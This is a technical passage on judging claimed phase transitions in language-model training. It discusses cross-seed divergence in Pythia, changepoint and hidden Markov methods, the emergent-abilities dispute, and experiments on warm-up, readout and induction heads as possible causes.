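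Rescaling the step axis doesn't move a turning point, and neither does taking the logarithm or square root of every value on the curve, since the smallest value stays the smallest.

This holds only for rescaling the finished curve. Taking the square root of each token's divergence before averaging gives a different average, which may turn at a different step. A different distance measure can also move a turning point, as can a different mix of tokens. The invented numbers below show how:

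| Step | Common tokens | Rare tokens | Average, 80% common | Average, 95% common | Average, 20% common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 256 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.144 | 0.126 | 0.216 |
| 512 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.340 |

The average is lowest at step 256 in the first mix, 512 in the second and 128 in the third, although the models are the same. Plotting common and rare tokens separately would show that their curves change direction at different steps.

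### Bracketing a boundary between checkpoints

The checkpoints at steps 128, 256 and 512 only bracket the first turning point, so the true minimum could be at step 180 or 400.

If we fit a curve through the three points, the step at its minimum depends on the axis. With the values for 80 percent common tokens, a parabola has its minimum at step 310 on a logarithmic axis and at step 360 on a linear one. The bracket is the same on both axes, so it is better to report the bracket than a fitted step.

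Bends are harder to bracket. If a curve is flat from step 8 to step 16 and falls from 16 to 32, the fall could have begun at any point between 8 and 32. What counts as flat also depends on the noise. More test text might reveal a small earlier decline, and the bend would then seem to come sooner.

### Resampling documents and seeds

A bracket is only reliable if the three values are in the right order. One can check this with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that estimates how much a result would vary by drawing new samples from the existing data. Cross-seed divergence varies with both the documents and the runs, so the procedure has to resample both:

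1. Draw documents at random from the test set until there are as many as before. Allow repeats, so that some documents appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw seeds in the same way, keeping all the checkpoints of each run together.
3. Recompute the curve from this draw and note the step at which it turns.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range of steps that contains 95 percent of the turning points.

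Each draw has to use the same documents and seeds at every step. A document on which runs always disagree then raises the whole curve and has less effect on where the curve turns.

Drawing seeds with replacement can select the same run more than once, and a run has zero divergence from itself. When five seeds are drawn from five, on average two of the ten pairs consist of the same run twice. Including these pairs would lower the average divergence by about a fifth, so the calculation should leave them out. Five seeds also allow only 126 different draws, compared with 92,378 for ten, so an interval based on five is rough.

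It may seem simpler to resample the ten pairs directly, but pairs that share a run are not independent. Five runs form ten pairs, and 30 of the 45 ways to choose two of those pairs involve a shared run. Suppose each run has its own tendency to be far from the others, with variance a, and each pair adds some unrelated noise, with variance e. For n runs, the variance of the average divergence is then

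4a/n + 2e/(n(n − 1)).

Treating the pairs as independent gives 4a/(n(n − 1)) for the first term, which is too small by a factor of n − 1. If differences between runs dominate the variance, the estimated standard error will be half the true value with five seeds and a third of it with ten.

The bootstrap can place a turning point only at an existing checkpoint. If every draw puts the minimum at step 256, the interval appears to have no width, but the minimum could still be anywhere from step 128 to step 512. The final range should therefore extend to the neighbouring checkpoints on both sides.

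### Changepoint detection

An algorithm can choose the boundaries instead of a person. PELT, short for "pruned exact linear time", is a common one. In its simplest form, it divides a series of values into segments so as to minimise

the sum of squared distances from each segment's mean + penalty × number of boundaries.

Without the penalty, the best solution would put a boundary between every two values that differ.

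When the series is smooth, the number of boundaries PELT reports depends largely on the penalty. The numbers from 1 to 10, for example, rise in a straight line with no boundaries, but a model with constant segments can only represent them as a series of steps. A single segment has a squared error of 82.5. One boundary in the middle reduces this to 20, two boundaries reduce it to 9, and three reduce it to 5. PELT therefore reports no boundary with a penalty of 70, one with a penalty of 20, two with 10 and three with 3.

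The spacing of the checkpoints also affects where a boundary falls, because the basic method treats the values as an evenly spaced list. Suppose a quantity rises steadily from each checkpoint to the next across 19 Pythia checkpoints, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, roughly doubling up to 64,000, and then 143,000. If the penalty allows one boundary, PELT will put it in the middle of the list, and the second segment will start at the tenth or eleventh checkpoint, which is step 256 or 512. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a steady rise would instead give a boundary near step 72,000.

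In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) applied PELT to these same 19 checkpoints. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read linguistic information from each layer of a model, and measured how steeply their accuracy rises from layer to layer. In Pythia-410M, PELT placed a changepoint at step 256, with an average steepness of 39.57 before it and 66.02 after it. This could look like independent confirmation, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs are most alike at the same step.

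However, the increase comes almost entirely from one checkpoint. The steepness at step 1,000 is close to 300, the upper limit that Rahbar set for the fit, and he considers this value a likely fitting artefact. The average over the other nine checkpoints from step 256 onwards is about 40, the same as before the changepoint. From step 4,000 the values mostly lie between 10 and 30, which is lower than at the start, so any lasting change was a decline.

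PELT could not isolate the odd value because Rahbar required each segment to contain at least three checkpoints. It found no changepoint in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The result is therefore poor evidence for a boundary at step 256, even in the probes, and the analysis did not measure output distributions. Repeating it without the largest value, or with medians instead of means, would have revealed the problem.

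### Hidden Markov models

Hu and colleagues introduced a hidden Markov method that was later used to sort Pythia checkpoints into states, both by van der Wal and colleagues and by Elgaar and Amiri. Each state has its own typical values for the 14 statistics of the weights, and the hidden Markov model learns the probability of moving from one state to another.

The number of states has to come from somewhere. Hu and colleagues fitted models with different numbers of states to 80 percent of the runs and chose the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC) on the rest:

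BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable values in the model, n is the number of observations and L is the probability that the model gives to the data. The first term penalises extra states, much like the penalty in PELT.

They trained 40 runs in each of several settings. They also repeated the analysis with only one statistic, the L2 norm, which measures the overall size of the weights:

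| Training task | States with 14 statistics | States with the L2 norm only |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | 15 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | 5 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 5 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | 15 |
| Digit recognition (MNIST) | 6 | 11 |

In most rows, the same runs have two to three times as many states when the model is given fewer statistics about them. One reason may be that each extra state then adds fewer parameters. With 14 statistics, describing a state takes 119 numbers if the model includes all correlations (14 averages plus 105 variances and covariances). With one statistic, it takes only two.

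The CIFAR-100 result shows why the number of states is not a count of phases. Hu and colleagues describe this training as smooth. All 40 runs go through the states in the same order, and the size of the weights rises steadily. The method still divides training into five states, because a state with fixed typical values can't represent steady change. PELT has the same limitation.

These models are more useful for comparing runs. When Hu and colleagues removed two stabilising features from the image classifier, BIC still chose five states, but the runs no longer all took the same path. Runs that went directly to one state needed an average of 3,530 steps to reach a set accuracy, while those that passed through another state first needed 7,260.

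Elgaar and Amiri tried one to 20 states for their Pythia runs. Five states scored best on both BIC and a related criterion that penalises states less. Five is therefore a reasonable choice among hidden Markov models for these data, but the comparison didn't include a model without states. The spacing of checkpoints can also affect the result. In a full Pythia run, 143 of the 154 checkpoints are at step 1,000 or later, so a separate state for the first 512 steps would do little to improve a model's fit to all of them.

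### Comparing segments with a smooth curve

To test whether a boundary improves predictions, one can fit a segmented curve and a smooth curve with about the same number of adjustable values, then compare how well they predict runs that weren't used for fitting. The smooth curve might be a spline, which joins short curved pieces without corners. If the segmented curve doesn't predict the new runs better, the data don't show that the change was abrupt.

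For cross-seed divergence, the two sets of runs must not share any pairs. With ten seeds, one can fit both curves to the ten pairs formed by seeds 0 to 4 and test them on the ten pairs formed by seeds 5 to 9, leaving out the 25 pairs that mix the groups. Repeating this with other splits of the seeds shows how much the answer depends on the split.

Rahbar included a check of this kind for the accuracy curves across layers, comparing the fits of a straight line, an S-curve and a sudden step. If the step doesn't fit clearly better than the S-curve, he treats the data as consistent with both. He reports no such comparison for the training series he gave to PELT.

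Runs with held-out seeds test only whether a feature recurs. They use the same learning-rate schedule and checkpoint spacing as the other runs, so an artefact of either will recur too.

### A claim of phase transitions in a small transformer

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that several measures together show an abrupt change that is not visible in the loss curve. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. At each checkpoint, they generated 30,000 characters from the model, split the text into words, and counted a word as correct if it occurred anywhere in the training corpus. They followed training up to 600 "steps" or "epochs", terms they use interchangeably, so it is unclear how much text the model had seen.

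Between about 230 and 250, the average length of correct words began to rise along an S-curve, from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell. Hong and Hong also cut the text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. If the words of one kind occurred at random, the counts should roughly follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. They therefore tracked the ratio

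D = variance / mean,

together with the KL divergence between the counts and a Poisson distribution. For correct words, D began near 1 and ended below it. For incorrect words, it began below 1 and ended near it. Hong and Hong take the agreement between these measures as evidence against an artefact.

The two curves for D aren't separate evidence, because a window with c correct words always has 21 − c incorrect ones. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. Both counts then have variance 21q(1 − q), and their means are 21q for correct words and 21(1 − q) for incorrect words. Dividing variance by mean gives D = 1 − q for correct words and D = q for incorrect words. As q rises from near 0 to near 1, D falls from near 1 to near 0 for correct words and rises from near 0 to near 1 for incorrect words. A growing share of correct words is therefore enough to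 produce the reported reversal.

The KL divergence also rises with the share of the window that a kind of word fills, so it is small for rare kinds and large for common ones. A Poisson distribution is also a poor standard for a kind that fills most of the window. If 90 percent of words are correct, the average count is 18.9, and a Poisson distribution with that mean puts more than a quarter of its probability on counts above 21, which are impossible because the window holds only 21 words.

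The other two measures could also change this way in a model that improves smoothly. A word is correct only if all its letters are, so longer words should appear along an S-curve even on a linear axis, as p¹⁰ did. The number of distinct incorrect words should peak partway through training, because early errors repeat the same few fragments and late errors are rare.

A rising share of correct words doesn't fully explain the supposed transition. D for correct words briefly returned towards 1 then, while their KL divergence from the Poisson distribution peaked. If words were independent, the KL divergence should have fallen as D approached 1. Correct words may have clustered for a while, perhaps because some passages repeated a correct word and others were mostly errors. Hong and Hong report the change in all five seeds, so it is probably not a chance fluctuation. But this change is a much narrower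 finding than a reorganisation confirmed by many independent measures.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already had a similar argument about model size. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that large language models had "emergent abilities", which seemed to appear suddenly on graphs of accuracy against the logarithm of model size or training computation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If an answer counts only when every token is right, a steady improvement per token can look like a sudden leap, as in the ten-token example. With continuous scores, most of the jumps became gradual, although the paper didn't rule out that some abilities might appear abruptly.

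All-or-nothing scores often measure what users need. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, so a sudden rise in correct sums matters in practice even if the model learned gradually, but the rise isn't evidence that the learning was sudden.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) plotted performance against pre-training loss instead of model size. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scores. Such a flat stretch is harder to dismiss than an S-curve, because a truly constant value stays constant on any axis. With noisy data, though, a constant value is hard to distinguish from a very slow rise.

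*Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025) points to variation between seeds as another source of jumps. On some tasks, runs of the same size either succeed or fail, with few in between, and the proportion that succeed changes gradually with size. With only one model per size, performance could therefore appear to jump even if the average over many seeds rises gradually. Averaging can also hide sharp changes that occur at different times in different runs, so it helps to plot each seed separately.

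Hong and Hong say that their work avoids the criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues because D and KL divergence are continuous measures. But they compute both from generated text, and they contradict themselves about how they generated it, mentioning both a temperature of 1, which normally means random sampling, and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable character. With greedy decoding, if the probability of "u" after "yo" rises from 0.49 to 0.51 and overtakes that of a space, the model switches from never writing "you" to always writing it. A continuous measure of the generated text can therefore jump even when the probabilities barely change.

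Cross-seed KL divergence doesn't have this problem because it is computed directly from the probabilities. It can still bend for the other reasons given above, because those also apply to continuous quantities like p(t).

### Grading the cross-seed boundaries

Fehlauer and colleagues describe four phases, separated by three boundaries. The last boundary differs between large and small models, so there are four cases to judge.

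| Boundary | Kind | Bracket | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 16, start of the sharp convergence | Bend | 8 to 32 | Weak |
| Step 256, runs most alike | Turning point | 128 to 512 | Strong within Pythia |
| Step 2,000, larger models | Turning point | 1,000 to 4,000 | Moderate |
| Step 2,000, smallest models | Bend | 1,000 to 4,000 | Weak as an exact boundary |

The bend at step 16 could appear without any change in how the models learn. Pythia's learning rate rises in proportion to the step during warm-up, so the sum of the learning rates so far grows roughly with the square of the step. If divergence fell in proportion to this sum, only 1/256 of the fall up to step 256 would have happened by step 16, 1/64 by step 32, 1/16 by step 64 and 1/4 by step 128. On a logarithmic axis, such a curve looks flat at first and then drops, and readers might put the bend anywhere from step 16 to step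 64. The actual curve may not follow this formula, but step 16 is best treated as a rough estimate of when the change becomes visible.

The turning point at step 256 is much better supported, because it doesn't depend on the choice of axis and appears at all five model sizes, four of which have no known outliers. The mix of tokens probably doesn't matter much either, since all the token groups that Fehlauer and colleagues examined follow nearly the same falling curve until about this step. Their measurements on grammatical sentence pairs broadly agree.

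The turning point at step 2,000 in the larger models is less certain. The divergence falls slowly afterwards, so a small error could shift the peak to a neighbouring checkpoint. Common and rare tokens behave differently by this stage, so the turning point might come earlier or later on another test set. The outlier run at 410M adds to the uncertainty. Resampling documents and seeds would be particularly useful here. The warm-up also ends within the bracket, at step 1,430, and may cause the turn, which needs separate testing.

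In the smallest models, the divergence mostly rises and then levels off, so the boundary is a bend in the curve. On a linear axis covering all 143,000 steps, the first 2,000 take up only 1.4 percent of the width, and the whole rise would look like a jump at the left edge. It is reasonable to say that most of the separation happens early, but not that a new phase begins at a particular step.

### A checklist

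1. Decide whether the boundary is a turning point or a bend. For a bend, state the measure and the axis along with the step.
2. Plot the curve on plain and logarithmic axes, and repeat it with a second distance measure.
3. Use log-probabilities where possible, not all-or-nothing scores or greedily generated text.
4. Report the neighbouring checkpoints as a bracket, and compare them with each other to rule out a spike from a single checkpoint.
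5. Resample documents and whole runs, never individual pairs.
6. Plot each seed and each group of tokens separately before relying on the average.
7. If an algorithm chose the boundary, vary its penalty or number of states, thin out the checkpoints, and leave out the most extreme value.
8. Run the same algorithm on an artificial smooth curve, such as p(t), at the same checkpoints. If it finds a similar boundary there, the original result is weak evidence.
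9. Test the segmented curve against a smooth one on held-out runs.
10. When several measures agree, work out whether they would also agree if the model improved steadily.
11. Note anything scheduled inside the bracket, such as the end of the warm-up or a change in checkpoint spacing, because it affects every seed at the same step.

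## Testing what causes a boundary

Two events in training can happen at the same step without one causing the other. This is most likely in the first few thousand steps, when nearly everything about a model is changing and few public checkpoints exist.

Several things happen in Pythia at about the time runs with different seeds stop growing apart. The warm-up ends. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a burst of change around then in the readout, the final table of weights that turns a model's internal state into a score for each token. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that Pythia models do worst at indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John, at about the same point. Induction heads probably form around then too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that they formed after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens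 in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022.

| Event in Pythia | Steps |
|---|---|
| Runs stop growing apart | Between 1,000 and 4,000 |
| Warm-up ends | 1,430 |
| Readout changes most | 512 to 1,600 |
| Indirect object identification is at its worst | 1,000 or 2,000, depending on model size |
| Induction heads form, if they need 2.5 to 5 billion tokens | About 1,200 to 2,400 |

Chance alone could produce some of this overlap. The checkpoints that Fehlauer and colleagues used leave five gaps between steps 128 and 4,000. If two unrelated events are equally likely to fall in any of these gaps, they fall in the same gap 20 percent of the time and in the same or neighbouring gaps 52 percent. With four candidate causes, the chance that at least one falls in the same gap as the boundary is 59 percent.

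A boundary is also easy to explain after it has been found. Rahbar predicted that his measure of steepness would jump when induction heads form. When the changepoint came earlier, at step 256, he linked it instead to an initial consolidation of the model's representations.

### The learning-rate warm-up

Pythia's learning rate rises linearly for the first 1,430 steps (1 percent of the run) and then falls along a cosine curve. This warm-up covers all of the uniform and sharp-convergence phases and about two thirds of the sharp-divergence phase. The rate is about 1 percent of its peak at step 16, 18 percent at step 256 and 70 percent at step 1,000.

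Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the learning-rate warm-up may create artefacts, because it coincides with the fastest changes in the models' behaviour. For example, a higher learning rate makes each batch change a model's predictions more. Runs with different seeds train on different batches at any given step, so a rising rate could push their predictions apart, and the predictions might stop diverging only because the rate stops rising.

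The fall in the learning rate can't explain why runs begin to reconverge at about step 2,000. According to He and colleagues, who used Pythia's schedule in their own experiments, the rate is still within 0.2 percent of its peak at step 4,769. Its later fall could also bring runs back together, by shrinking the effect of recent batches.

Fehlauer and colleagues partly address the concern about the warm-up. Their three smallest models, with 14, 31 and 70 million parameters, use the same learning rate schedule, yet model size still affects how much their runs converge. The schedule therefore can't be the only thing that determines how similar the runs are.

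This reply doesn't address the timing of the boundaries. All five model sizes have a warm-up of the same length, so if the warm-up set the timing, every size should turn at about the same step, as they do at step 256. It also doesn't cover the comparison between these three models and the two larger ones, whose lower peak learning rates could explain some of the stronger reconvergence in larger models.

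### Changing the warm-up

The deciding experiment is to train several seeds with each of several warm-up lengths and see whether the boundaries move. To know what to expect, we can again use the sum of the learning rates so far as a measure of progress. If the warm-up lasts W steps, this sum after t steps, in units of the peak rate, is about

t² / 2W during the warm-up, and t − W/2 shortly after it.

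The table shows where Pythia's turning points, taken to be exactly at steps 256 and 2,000, would move if each came at a fixed value of this sum. The last column shows where the later one would move if its step number instead stayed in the same ratio to the step at which warm-up ends as in Pythia.

| Warm-up length | Earlier turning point, fixed sum | Later turning point, fixed sum | Later turning point, tied to the end of the warm-up |
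|---|---|---|---|
| 358 | 128 | 1,460 | 500 |
| 715 | 181 | 1,640 | 1,000 |
| 1,430 (Pythia) | 256 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5,720 | 512 | 3,830 | 8,000 |

If the warm-up had no influence, both turning points would stay at 256 and 2,000 in every row.

A boundary that moves can still mark a real stage of learning. It probably does if it stays at a fixed sum of learning rates, with the warm-up only affecting how soon the model gets there. If the boundary follows the end of the warm-up, the schedule is the more likely cause. Another test is to train at a low, constant rate from the start, with no warm-up. If a turning point still appears, the end of a warm-up can't be the cause.

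He and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They trained 31-million-parameter models on Pythia's data for 4,769 steps, with the same starting weights and data order, and halved the warm-up to 715 steps in one of them. The readout still changed most at step 1,024, and its features (groups of tokens whose weights move together) still typically peaked at step 64.

However, halving the warm-up may be too small a change to detect with their checkpoints, which roughly double in step number. If progress depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, an event at step 64 would move only to step 45, and one at step 1,024 to about 720. Both new steps lie midway between two checkpoints on a logarithmic axis. The shorter warm-up did speed up learning, lowering the loss at step 1,024 by 0.52 nats.

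They also trained a model with a warm-up of 5,720 steps, but left it out of the comparison because it never reached the peak learning rate. It may be their most useful run for this question, because the same two events should move by a full checkpoint, to steps 128 and 2,048.

These models have only one run per setting, so they can't be used to measure cross-seed divergence. But their checkpoints are public, so one could measure how far each checkpoint's output distribution is from the unigram distribution. If a longer warm-up delays the models' move away from the unigram distribution, it probably also delays the first turning point, since the two coincide in Pythia.

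*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) varies the warm-up length and peak learning rate in Llama-style models, then keeps the rate constant. It compares the runs by validation loss, but repeating this schedule with several seeds would also show whether late reconvergence needs a falling learning rate.

### The readout's own timing

Every measure that compares output distributions depends on the readout, which is also still being trained. A model's internal state can therefore contain information before its outputs reflect it. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues could tell from the internal state whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural with 93 percent accuracy, but the model chose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" no better than chance. By step 2,000, both their predictions from the internal state and the model's verb choices were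 perfect on the simplest sentences.

To test whether the readout affects the timing of such changes, they varied its learning rate and left the rate for the rest of the network alone:

| Readout's learning rate | Typical peak of its features | Step at which it changes most |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 128 | 2,048 |
| Normal | 64 | 1,024 |
| Four times normal | 32 | 512 |

At step 128, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 1.20 nats below normal. By the end of training, all the models' losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. Changing the learning rate of a single component can therefore move an early boundary with little effect on the final loss.

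The rise in cross-seed divergence after step 256 could partly come from readouts starting to reflect differences already present in the internal states. This effect is probably small on English, which made up most of the text Fehlauer and colleagues used. When He and colleagues combined Pythia-1B's internal states from step 256 with the readouts of other checkpoints, the best combination lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats on English, compared with 1.5 nats on a mixture of nine languages.

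### Induction heads and the in-context learning score

An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects earlier tokens and uses information from them. An induction head is an attention head that predicts the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Suppose an article contains the name Okafor, which the tokeniser splits into "Ok" and "afor". When "Ok" appears again, an induction head makes "afor" more likely to come next.

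This usually takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer records the preceding token at each position, so at the first "afor" it records "Ok". The induction head in a later layer then attends to the position where "Ok" is recorded and raises the probability of the token there, "afor".

Fehlauer and colleagues did not look for these heads directly. They computed an in-context learning score, which measures how much a longer context helps:

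score = average surprisal of token 500 given the preceding 50 tokens − its average surprisal given the preceding 400.

If the averages are 5.0 and 4.4 bits, the score is 0.6 bits. The score begins to rise at about step 2,000, when the runs begin to reconverge. Fehlauer and colleagues take the rise as a sign that induction heads are forming.

A longer context could also help in other ways, for example by making the topic clearer. But *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that a sudden rise in a similar score comes mainly from copying. That score compares the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The rise disappeared when the score was computed only on texts in which copying could predict neither token.

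### How induction heads could make runs agree

Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads make runs' predictions more similar by stabilising training, but the heads could also do this by making some tokens easy to predict. If every run can copy "afor" from earlier in the text, they will all give it a high probability and so agree on that token, even if training is no more stable than before.

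This could have a large effect on the average. In the data that Şahin and colleagues used, 31.7 percent of tokens completed a pair that had already occurred in the same context. If the divergence between runs fell from 0.4 to 0.1 nats on a third of tokens and stayed at 0.4 on the rest, the average would fall to 0.3, which would look like reconvergence in the overall curve.

One could check this without training new models, by plotting the cross-seed divergence separately for tokens that complete a repeated pair and for all others. If only the repeated pairs reconverge, copying is probably the direct cause. If the other tokens reconverge too, the explanation must involve something broader, such as more stable training or models getting closer to the true distribution.

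Pythia's smallest models, with 14 million parameters, don't reconverge during training. They are presumably large enough to form induction heads, since a model with only 3 million parameters can. If they do form them, induction heads can't be sufficient for reconvergence.

### Suppressing or hastening induction heads

A stronger test is to change when induction heads form and see whether the timing of reconvergence shifts too. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* used this approach on BERT, encouraging or suppressing attention between grammatically related words during training to test how that attention affects the model's performance. It warns that such an intervention may also change some related factor, which could be the real cause.

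Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that models could combine information from neighbouring tokens within the attention computation, which meant the induction mechanism needed only one layer. More recent studies change the training signal.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained two-layer transformers with 3 million parameters. They identified the tokens most closely tied to the induction mechanism and multiplied their contribution to the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and matched repeated text more strongly. Wang and Murfet used four seeds per weight, which gives six pairs for each, so models like these could also be used to measure cross-seed divergence.

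The effect of such an intervention depends on its timing. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gave induction tokens extra weight for short periods. This delayed or prevented induction when done early in training, but sped it up when done at steps 4,000 to 4,500 or 5,000 to 5,500. An experiment meant to make induction heads form sooner should therefore measure whether they did.

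Şahin and colleagues ran the test closest to Pythia. They trained billion-parameter models with Pythia's settings for 19,900 steps, and in one of them left out of the loss every token that completed a repeated pair. This gave the model much less reason to learn to copy. To check that the effect didn't come merely from training on fewer tokens, they trained another model with the same number of tokens left out at random. At step 5,000, they tested all three on repeated sequences of random tokens:

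| Tokens left out of the loss | Accuracy at continuing the repetition |
|---|---|
| None | 93.7% |
| Random ones | 93.5% |
| Those that copying could predict | 13.3% |

The model trained without copyable tokens never had the sudden rise in the token-50 and token-500 score. It still learned tasks that can't be solved by copying, such as giving a country's capital after a few examples, at about the same time as the ordinary model. It did so without the usual burst of induction heads, although earlier researchers had suggested that the formation of these heads marks the start of many such abilities, partly because the heads and the abilities appear together.

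The same design could test reconvergence, but no published study seems to have done so. The main results used one seed per setting, and two extra runs used a different number format and different hardware. A suitable experiment would train at least five seeds with each of the three losses and compare their divergence from step 1,000 to step 20,000. If all three groups began to reconverge at the same step, strong induction heads would not be necessary for reconvergence.

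The comparison should use only tokens that copying can't predict. One of the models isn't trained to predict copyable tokens, and that alone could make its runs diverge on those tokens. Its overall loss at step 5,000 was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model.

### Models without attention

Another test is to measure cross-seed divergence in an architecture that has no attention, and therefore no induction heads in the usual sense. If its runs also diverge and then reconverge, the pattern doesn't require attention heads.

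The Mamba and RWKV versions of the Parc models were trained on fewer tokens than it took for induction heads to form in the transformers that Olsson and colleagues studied, so longer runs would be needed.

A recurrent model may learn to copy without attention heads, so the experiment should include the test with repeated random tokens. If reconvergence occurs in a recurrent model that copies well, that would show that attention heads aren't necessary for it, but copying could still be the cause.

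### Phases in internal representations

Fehlauer and colleagues note a further coincidence. Li and colleagues (2025) found similarly distinct phases in the effective rank of language models' internal representations. Effective rank measures how many directions the representations spread over. A common definition is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the spread in direction i. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

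Changes in effective rank may not be independent evidence for the same phases. A model that predicts token frequencies regardless of context needs almost the same final internal state at every position, which would tend to lower the effective rank. As it starts to use context, its states have to vary more. The rank and the outputs could therefore change together because both reflect the same learning, without either causing the other.

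Information in an internal state may also have no influence on the outputs. Xun trained simple classifiers to read answers from the internal states of Pythia models, and the classifiers were almost perfect from step 1,000. But shifting the states in the direction the classifiers used had no detectable effect on the models' answers in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint. To show that an internal change causes a boundary, researchers have to alter that change and measure the effect on the outputs.

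### Altering a checkpoint directly

Dahiya and Blondin did this for the dip in indirect object identification. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M ranks the correct name higher only 32 percent of the time. The dip also appears in all nine other runs of this size that they checked. The model's loss on ordinary text keeps falling throughout.

They identified attention heads that promote the repeated name and replaced their outputs with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated. This shifted the preference towards the correct name at all three model sizes they studied in detail. They then took the head that most strongly suppresses the repeated name in the finished model and copied its weights into the checkpoint at the bottom of the dip. This raised accuracy from 32 to 69 percent at 160M. Across the three sizes, it closed 35 to 68 percent of the gap between the checkpoint's average preference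 and the finished model's.

One could similarly test the role of induction heads in reconvergence by disabling them in every run, for example at step 8,000, and recomputing the cross-seed divergence. Disabling other heads that matter equally for the loss would show how much of any increase comes from general damage to the models. If the divergence rose much more without the induction heads than without the other heads, the induction heads would be helping the runs agree at that step.

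This would test only the direct effect of induction heads. It couldn't show whether they had stabilised training earlier, because the remaining weights would still reflect that training. Dahiya and Blondin similarly acknowledge that their experiments explain why the models prefer the wrong name during the dip, but not why copying develops before suppression. Explaining that order would require changing the data or intervening during training.
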